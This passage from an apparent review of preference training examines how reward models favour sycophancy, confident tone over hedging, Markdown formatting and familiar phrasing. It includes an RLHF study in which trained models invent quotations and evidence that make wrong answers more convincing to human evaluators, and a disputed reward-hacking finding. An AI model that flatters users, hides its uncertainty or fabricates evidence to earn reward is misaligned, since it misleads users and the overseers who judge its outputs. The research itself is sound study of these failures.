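Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why B might be positive. Raters may like an answer that seems supportive even if they don't share the user's mistaken belief, or they may share it and choose the answer that agrees with them. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts. The researchers state this as a conjecture and don't test it.

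The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, since voters there judge answers to their own prompts. But across all claims, the gap is slightly larger in HH-RLHF (10.6 points) than in Chatbot Arena (8.6 points), and the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. A proper test would have the people who wrote the prompts and strangers judge the same answers.

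### Measuring the tilt and testing its predictions

To measure how often the tilt is positive, Shapira and colleagues used questions from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 tests in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. These questions cover agreement and retreat but not praise. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

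Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer. On most prompts, correction scored higher, so optimisation should reduce sycophancy there. The net effect also depends on how large the difference in reward is on each prompt.

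The two instructions may also have produced answers that differed in more than agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that supportive answers may sound more encouraging or assertive, and they did not control for length. Reward models can strongly favour longer answers, so differences in length could have changed how some prompts were classified, in either direction. Not every prompt clearly involves a false belief, either. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

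They then split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-n sampling to a different model, a fine-tuned Llama 3. As n increased, the sycophancy rate rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative one. Some of this was almost guaranteed, because the reward model that measured the tilt also picked the answers. But the result shows that a tilt measured on one model's deliberately agreeable and corrective answers can predict how sycophancy changes in another model's ordinary answers.

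### Wrong suggestions on questions the reward model can answer

A reward model might favour a user's wrong answer just because it can't identify the right one. To rule this out, Fein and colleagues kept only questions where the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggestion to the user's message and recorded how often the reward model favoured it. The questions came from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics.

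| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. The Allen Institute's model comes closest to following the user, since it favours a correct suggestion almost always and a wrong one more than half the time. The DeBERTa model seems unreliable rather than biased towards agreement, since it favours the suggestion about equally often whether it is right or wrong, although it had scored the correct answer highest on all these questions.

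Some of the effect may come from mentioning the answer, as in the experiments on multiple-choice letters. A policy would still benefit, because the reward goes up either way. These tests cover only agreement with a stated answer, and Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores.

### Do reward models misread raters?

More accurate reward models should reduce sycophancy if the current ones get raters' preferences wrong, but if raters do like agreement, more accurate models will reproduce that preference more faithfully. Shapira and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe sycophancy as a feature of the preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. Their theory can't show which explanation is right, however, because it assumes a reward model that has learned the raters' preferences from unlimited data.

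The three Skywork reward models share a training pipeline but start from different language models. They favoured wrong suggestions 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. If each had simply learned the same raters' preferences, these rates should be closer together. The smallest model did worst, which suggests that some of the error comes from the model's own limits. The comparison is imperfect because each model was tested only on questions it could answer correctly, so the three sets of questions differed.

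Raters clearly contribute too. Sharma and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues both found a modest preference for agreement in human comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters have good reason to prefer agreement, but the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. It would then favour agreement with invalid claims as well, even if raters would have rejected it.

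As with length, raters probably have a mild and often sensible preference for agreement, and the reward model turns it into a bonus that applies too widely. Raters who can't spot a persuasive falsehood add to the problem, and neither a larger reward model nor more comparisons of the same kind would correct their mistakes.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using grading instructions that emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, emphasising these values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it.

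### What happened in training

Direct evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Sharma and colleagues first used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. This made the answers less likely to adopt the user's wrong suggestions or repeat the user's misattributions of poems. These errors became even less likely when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, so without that exchange the preference model was failing to reward some truthfulness.

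During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely both to give biased feedback and to repeat misattributions. Repeated misattributions had become less common under best-of-n, but the two experiments used different starting models and prompts, so the algorithm may not explain the difference. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues suspected that pretraining and fine-tuning also contributed to it.

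In a harder test, they instructed a model to agree with misconceptions and drew 4,096 answers to each. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model still picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%, presumably the cases where none of the 4,096 answers was truthful.

Shapira and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama 3 model became more sycophantic after further training with PPO. Yang and colleagues tested models trained with DPO or a related method, and found that preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. DPO is designed to optimise the same penalised objective as RLHF. One would expect small average changes if the tilt is positive on some prompts and negative on others.

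The largest late increase in their results came after preference training. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These rewards normally come from checking answers automatically, so raters' preferences are not an obvious explanation for the increase. The comparisons use finished checkpoints rather than repeated runs at different values of β, so they don't show how much agreement a stronger KL penalty would have prevented.

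## Confident tone: why certainty scores better than hedging, 2023 to 2026

A confident tone can raise the score of almost any answer, whereas sycophancy depends on what the user believes or has written. A model can answer the question about boiling an egg with "About ten minutes" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think about ten minutes". The second reply is better if the model has good reason for doubt, because the user then knows to check. Training with a reward model that always prefers the first reply will teach the model to leave out that warning.

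### Two kinds of confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. If a model is 90% confident in half of its answers and gets 70% of them right, and is 60% confident in the rest and gets 60% right, its ECE is 10 percentage points.

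A language model's confidence can mean the probability it internally assigns to an answer. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) measured this on questions for the United States medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, the option was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

The other kind is verbal confidence, which a model expresses in its text, either as a number or in a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". A user who reads only the text doesn't see the internal probabilities. Training can change one kind without changing the other, so evidence about internal calibration isn't enough to show whether a model sounds too sure.

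### Internal probabilities before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the pretrained model as highly calibrated and found that post-training made it considerably less so. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that RLHF may cause overconfidence by sharpening the model's probabilities.

The formula for the best policy under the penalty shows how this could happen even with an unbiased reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and that A is right on 70% of such questions. Judges who know the right answer will prefer A 70% of the time. A reward model that can't tell the questions apart will then score A higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At β = 0.25, the best policy gives A a probability of 98.6%. Accuracy rises from 58% to 69% because the policy nearly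 always picks the likelier answer, but its confidence in A is almost 29 percentage points too high.

Later studies disagree about how common this is. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) treats answers with the same meaning as one answer, and by this measure finds that pretrained models are well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. It also compares pretrained, fine-tuned and DPO-trained versions of the open model Mistral-7B, and concludes that post-training can break this calibration. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that post-trained Qwen3 models have lower calibration error than their pretrained versions, across model sizes and with three ways of estimating confidence. The GPT-4 result therefore doesn't hold for every model, though the Qwen3 comparison covers all of post-training and so doesn't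 isolate the effect of the preference stage.

### Raters miss more errors in assertive answers

The evidence on verbal confidence is more consistent, and some of it comes from human raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check answers for ten kinds of error, while a separate group scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they take more work to find.

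In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers underestimated the number of factual errors, more so in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

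Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. They found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, but this could mean either that raters reward an assertive tone or that they perceive good answers as assertive. The error counts are better evidence because they compare the errors raters noticed with those a more careful check found.

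Their evidence about training was preliminary. At a given quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which was fine-tuned on preference scores without on-policy reinforcement learning. But the two models differ in many other ways. RLHF also does not remove every kind of caution. When asked how to make sloe gin, Llama 2 warned about the law and toxic ingredients and gave no recipe. Developers can reward safety warnings while their raters still penalise doubt about facts.

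### Reward models that favour high stated confidence

Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering multiple-choice questions. Two fine-tuned models gave a fairly wide range of ratings. Versions trained further, one with PPO and the other with DPO, gave mostly high ratings.

To find out whether the reward was responsible, Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a random confidence rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in their rating, reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher one. They did this for both the better and the worse answer in a pair, although high confidence should have counted against the worse one. When the worse answer had the high rating and the better one the low rating, the reward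 models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without ratings.

They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with ordinary PPO. Across six datasets, accuracy generally improved but calibration worsened. The training prompts never asked for a confidence rating, so the policies can't have learned to give high ratings by being rewarded for them directly. A more general reward for sounding sure is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

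Leng and colleagues also tried two repairs. The first fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. Compared with ordinary PPO, it lowered Llama 3's calibration error on grade-school mathematics by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score r, which it calculates with the confidence rating removed:

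adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − running average of r) · (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 2 receives 2.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 at a confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at a confidence of 0.1.

This rewards a policy for expressing doubt about its low-scoring answers, and it reduced calibration error. But the adjustment is linear in the confidence rating s, so apart from the KL penalty, the best rating is always 0 or 1, even when the policy has a 70% chance of being right. Both fixes also treat the reward model's or the raters' preferences as a guide to correctness, so they would also reward confidence in a persuasive falsehood that scores well.

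### The same answer with and without a hedge

People rarely ask a chatbot for a number from 0 to 10, so a test with ordinary phrases is closer to normal use. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", using the five reward models and four benchmarks from their sycophancy test. They argue that a good reward model should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

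All five reward models generally scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. They also picked the correct answer less often when it was hedged, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In a separate test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then measured whether each model tended to favor higher confidence on questions it could answer correctly. The last column of the table gives this correlation, where 1 is a perfect match.

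| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to direct wrong answer (range over benchmarks) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 points | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points | 0.068 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points | 0.182 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points | 0.271 |
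| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points | 0.350 |

The Allen Institute's model was the only exception to the preference for direct wrong answers. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, it preferred the hedged version 63% of the time.

The newer reward models penalize hedging more than DeBERTa does, though DeBERTa was the weakest at identifying correct answers, so its accuracy had less room to fall. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. On the mathematics questions they got wrong, the four newer models still scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version at least 99% of the time, so their preference for directness barely depended on whether they had identified the correct answer.

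Training depends most on how the reward model ranks a hedged wrong answer against a direct wrong answer. Suppose hedging lowers the reward by one point when the answer is right and raises it by one point when the answer is wrong. The policy then maximizes its expected reward by hedging whenever its answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. If hedging a wrong answer raises the reward by three points instead, the threshold rises to 75%. But if the reward model scores direct answers higher whether they are right or wrong, hedging always lowers the reward, so the policy with the highest expected reward never hedges.

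Fein and colleagues tested only one hedging phrase, on questions with definite answers, and did not train a policy on these rewards. A phrase that named the source of the doubt might score better. It is reasonable to prefer a direct correct answer, since a user gains nothing from unnecessary doubt, but it is not reasonable to prefer a false answer without a warning to the same answer with one.

### Why the penalty hardly registers a missing hedge

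Suppose a reference model hedges 30% of its answers to questions that are difficult for it and gives the other 70% directly. The reward model scores a direct answer 0.41 points higher than an otherwise identical hedged one, which is the gap that would result if judges preferred the direct answer 60% of the time.

| β | Share of answers with a hedge | Divergence (nats) | Penalty (points of reward) |
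|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.002% | 0.36 | 0.01 |

Removing every hedge can add as little as 0.36 nats of divergence under the ln(1/p) rule. A hedge is only a few tokens long, and a single token may determine whether the answer has one, as when it begins with "I'm" rather than "The". The rest of the answer can stay as likely as before, so the divergence can average less than 0.002 nats per token over 200 tokens.

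Hedged and confident openings are both ordinary English. Even if the reference model hedged 90% of these answers, removing all the hedges would add only 2.3 nats of KL divergence from it. A separate length penalty wouldn't preserve the hedges either, because removing them shortens the answers.

The loss to the user can be much larger than the divergence suggests. Suppose the reference model hedges 30% of its answers, and its direct answers are right 85% of the time and its hedged ones 50% of the time, so the hedge is a useful warning. Once training has removed the hedges, all the answers are direct and only 74.5% of them are right. The policy gives the same answers as before, but users can no longer tell which ones to check.

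### Convincing people of wrong answers

Even without confident phrases, an answer can sound sure if it is consistent and appears to cite evidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people.

For reading comprehension, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it with PPO on one of two reward models, a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes or a specific one based on human judgments of such arguments. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

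The evaluators were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. Most of the Upwork hires were teachers, writers, editors and students. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after |
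|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing between the two answers. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so they weren't making less effort.

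The starting model commonly invented evidence before RLHF, but this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it was more convincing. In one argument about academic publishing, the trained model made up quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. A policy could therefore use invented evidence more effectively while still writing fluent prose.

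### A dispute about the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. The training code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer, so the policy had little chance of learning to be right. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could not check the policy's arguments against the text.

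The critics first used the general reward model and reproduced the pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and restored the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking had disappeared. That definition is narrow, because if the reward rises while accuracy hardly moves, the model is still earning it through something other than correct answers. They also tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They ran no corrected training for programming, but they found that the code had cut off roughly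 a third of the problem descriptions, and suggested that a tight limit on output length might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique published as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that shortened inputs are common in reinforcement learning software and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The second argument is only partly convincing, because their evaluators could look at the passage and the reward model couldn't.

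The finding that people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers still holds, but the critique makes the experiment weak evidence about training in which the reward model has the relevant text. In ordinary chat there is often no such text to supply, and a reward model without the facts has to score the answer on how it sounds.

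## Lists, bold text, emoji and familiar phrasing, 2024 to 2026

The look of an answer can also raise its score. Chat models write in Markdown, which uses a few symbols to produce headings, bold text and lists. A model can answer the egg question with "About ten minutes, then put it in cold water", or it can put the same advice under a heading, as two numbered steps with "ten minutes" in bold and an emoji at the end. The second version adds no information, and its symbols are common on the web.

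### What people and GPT-4 chose

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured length and six features of format and phrasing in answers that judges had preferred or rejected. One of the six was an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here are five countries". One dataset held about 50,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users, and another held about 170,000 GPT-4 judgments from AlpacaEval.

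| Share of answers with the feature | People: preferred | People: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| List | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative opening | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

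Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with bold text and lists, GPT-4 more strongly. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4, unlike people, favours emoji and links. These counts are weak evidence of a bias because a model that writes better answers may also use more bold. AlpacaEval compares answers from 258 models with answers from GPT-4, so any difference in formatting between strong and weak models would look like a preference for formatting.

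In a third dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored answers separately for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases there and suggested that specific criteria draw attention away from format. Bold text appeared in 3.2% of preferred answers and 2.6% of rejected ones, which fits that explanation. Lists fit it less well, because the gap between preferred and rejected answers was 6.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the 7.2 points in the human votes.

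### The same answer with and without the formatting

To isolate each feature, the researchers removed it from answers that had it and left the rest unchanged. They made 200 pairs of original and edited answers per feature and had GPT-4 and six open preference models judge them. A judge with no bias would choose each version about half the time. Ties count as half a win, so GPT-4 scored 89.5% for bold because it preferred the bold version in 80% of pairs and called 19% a tie.

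| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise-Llama-3 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
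| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

Every judge in the table favoured bold. Of the six open models, only Zephyr, which is not in the table, usually preferred the plain version. The judges disagreed about emoji, which a policy trained on FsfairX would probably learn to avoid. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases. It favoured bold less strongly than the original did, but favoured lists more strongly.

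These percentages show how often the formatted version scored higher, but not by how much. A reward model that added a hundredth of a point for bold in every pair would reach 100%, but a bonus that small would rarely change which of two quite different answers won. The researchers didn't have people judge the same pairs, so the human evidence still comes only from the counts.

Formatting can outweigh content. In one of two examples that Zhang and colleagues print, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon. Both answers reached the correct 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more rigorous notation. When the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one instead. Because the researchers chose these two examples, we can't tell from them how often such reversals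 happen.

People can also let presentation outweigh accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The experiment varied length and grammar rather than Markdown, but it suggests the same weakness, because raters can spot a grammatical mistake without knowing the subject.

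### When formatting helps the reader

Some of this preference is sensible. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for five countries that start with S. GPT-4 preferred a numbered list to a comma-separated one, and the numbered list makes it easier to see that there are five. Emoji suit another user's request for a casual Twitter biography. But when a user asked for the category of a news headline, both models answered "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 chose the answer in bold.

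The value of a list depends on the request. Numbered steps help someone following a recipe who keeps looking away from the screen, and headings help a reader find one part of a long answer. Lists suit an argument less well because they can leave out how one point leads to the next.

The link between lists and better answers varies by type of question in RewardBench, the standard test for reward models. Among ordinary chat questions, only the better answer had a list in 3.7% of pairs, and only the worse answer had one in 0.6%. Among safety questions, those figures were 3.7% for the better answer and 8.4% for the worse, probably because the better answer to a dangerous request is often a short refusal. A reward model that learned a fixed bonus for lists would therefore be wrong about many safety questions, even if the bonus matched what people want in ordinary chat.

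### A few hundred comparisons are enough

Zhang and colleagues next tested how much biased data it takes to give a reward model such a bonus. They took comparisons from UltraFeedback and deleted those that contained bold text or lists. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, marked the formatted answer as better, and trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on the mixture.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
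|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The table's two columns come from separate reward models, one trained with added bold pairs and the other with added list pairs. The full set had 71,600 comparisons before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

The set-up made the bias easy to learn. The two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the label. The deletions had also removed every comparison in which a formatted answer lost. In ordinary data, some plain answers beat formatted ones, and outweighing them would probably take more biased pairs. Even so, a few hundred pairs could easily go unnoticed in a large dataset. The 57.5% in the first row shows that a reward model can slightly favor bold text even when its preference data contains none.

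### From the reward model to the policy

The researchers then optimised policies against these reward models. In best-of-n sampling from Llama 3 8B Instruct with a reward model trained on both kinds of biased pairs, raising n from 1 to 256 increased the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without biased pairs.

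These increases are small for a choice among 256 answers. If bold text had affected the score more than anything else, the chosen answer would have contained it for nearly every prompt where some of the answers did. Either the bonus for formatting was small compared with other differences in reward, or the model's formatting depended mostly on the prompt, so that answers to the same prompt were formatted much alike.

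Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started these runs from a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold, and compared PPO with two forms of DPO. In the offline form, the starting model wrote all the answers in advance, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set of five. In the iterative form, the latest policy wrote new answers in each of three rounds.

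| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval score, length-controlled | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |

Bold text spread much further with the two methods that train on the current policy's own answers. Once the policy starts using bold, more of its new answers contain it, so the reward model's scores can reinforce the habit more often. A fixed set of answers from a model that uses bold once in 270 attempts contains few examples to reinforce.

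The added bias wasn't necessary for this kind of growth. The researchers also report two existing models trained from the same starting point, using reward models with no biased pairs added. One used bold in 41.5% of answers and lists in 48.7%, and the other used bold in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. AlpacaEval scores rose a lot, which suggests the answers also improved in other ways, but the scores correct only for length, and GPT-4, which assigns them, tends to score answers with bold text higher.

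The KL penalty had little influence on the increase in bold text and lists. Raising the share of answers with bold text from 0.4% to 26.9% can add as little as 0.93 nats of divergence, which would subtract 0.09 points of reward at the β of 0.1 used for DPO. Raising the share with lists from 27.0% to 46.9%, as PPO did, can add as little as 0.09 nats, which would subtract about 0.001 points at PPO's initial β of 0.01.

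Zhang and colleagues also updated the reference model before each round of iterative DPO because this gave better results on similar prompts. Later rounds therefore did not penalize the bold text that earlier rounds had added.

### Separating style from content on a leaderboard

Formatting can also affect public rankings. In August 2024, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena published LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced a way to correct for it. The leaderboard already used a Bradley-Terry regression to give each model a strength based on the site's votes. LMSYS added four terms for style:

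P(A beats B) = logistic( strength of A − strength of B + Σ γ_k · z_k )

The four values z_k compare the two answers' lengths in tokens and their numbers of headings, lists and bold elements. For each feature, the group divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then normalised the result. Before normalisation, comparing a 520-token answer with a 500-token one gives 0.02, and comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 0.33. The coefficient γ_k measures how much feature k affects votes. Fitting all the terms together gives each model a strength that estimates how it would do if both answers had the same length and formatting, much as length-controlled win rates do for length alone.

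The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. If each feature was normalised to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal answer would win 56% of the time, and an answer with one standard deviation more bold would win 50.5% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain lists.

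| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The correction moved two small models down and Anthropic's models up. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. Although length had the largest coefficient, controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini further than controlling for length alone. Some models may differ more in formatting than in length, and a small change in a model's estimated strength can move it several places when other models are close to it.

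The regression can't show why voters prefer longer or more formatted answers. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which may make its answer both longer and more accurate. The regression would then attribute some of the effect of accuracy to style. It can also attribute some of the effect of style to content, because it leaves out features such as tone. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate these effects by changing the style of an answer while keeping its content fixed.

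### Llama 4 Maverick

A leaderboard gives developers a reason to optimise directly for voters' tastes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The version that people could download was different. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the tested version was labelled as optimised for conversation, and the site's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. Meta told The Verge that it was experimenting with different versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

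The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the released version to the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that it was updating its policies and that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". By 12 April, the released version ranked 32nd.

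The Decoder describes the experimental version's answers in the published battles as longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. This fits the other evidence about what voters like, but the fall from 2nd to 32nd doesn't measure the effect of style alone, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. The Decoder also notes that score differences between models were often marginal. The public statements don't explain how Meta customised the model, so it is unclear from this episode whether a stronger KL penalty would have made any difference.

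The experimental version of Maverick fell only three places under style control, perhaps because the original correction left out emoji and tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added both to the regression, counting emoji and using a Google language model to classify the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. With this change, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose.

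Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative, and even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena suggests that the wins for very negative answers come from users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. It also warns that cheerful answers might be better in other ways that the regression would not detect.

### Rewards for familiar phrasing

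Even without headings or emoji, an answer's phrasing can resemble one language model's writing more than another's. Fein and colleagues tested whether this resemblance affects the five reward models they had examined for other biases. They used 2,400 real user prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The answers came from 24 language models.

To calculate their measure for one of ten language models, m, the researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities that m assigns to an answer's tokens. They divide the sum by the answer's size in bytes, because different models divide text into tokens differently. They do the same with the other nine models and subtract the median of those nine results from m's result. The difference measures how much more typical the answer is of m than of the others. Finally, they calculate the rank correlation between this difference and the reward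 across all 4,800 answers.

Suppose model m gives an answer an average log-probability of −0.40 per byte, and the median for the other models is −0.50. The difference is +0.10, so the answer is more typical of m. If the median were −0.35, the difference would be −0.05, even though m's own score is the same. Subtracting the median therefore stops plain, predictable text from counting as any particular model's style.

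The average size of the correlations was about 0.1 for every reward model. Some individual correlations were larger:

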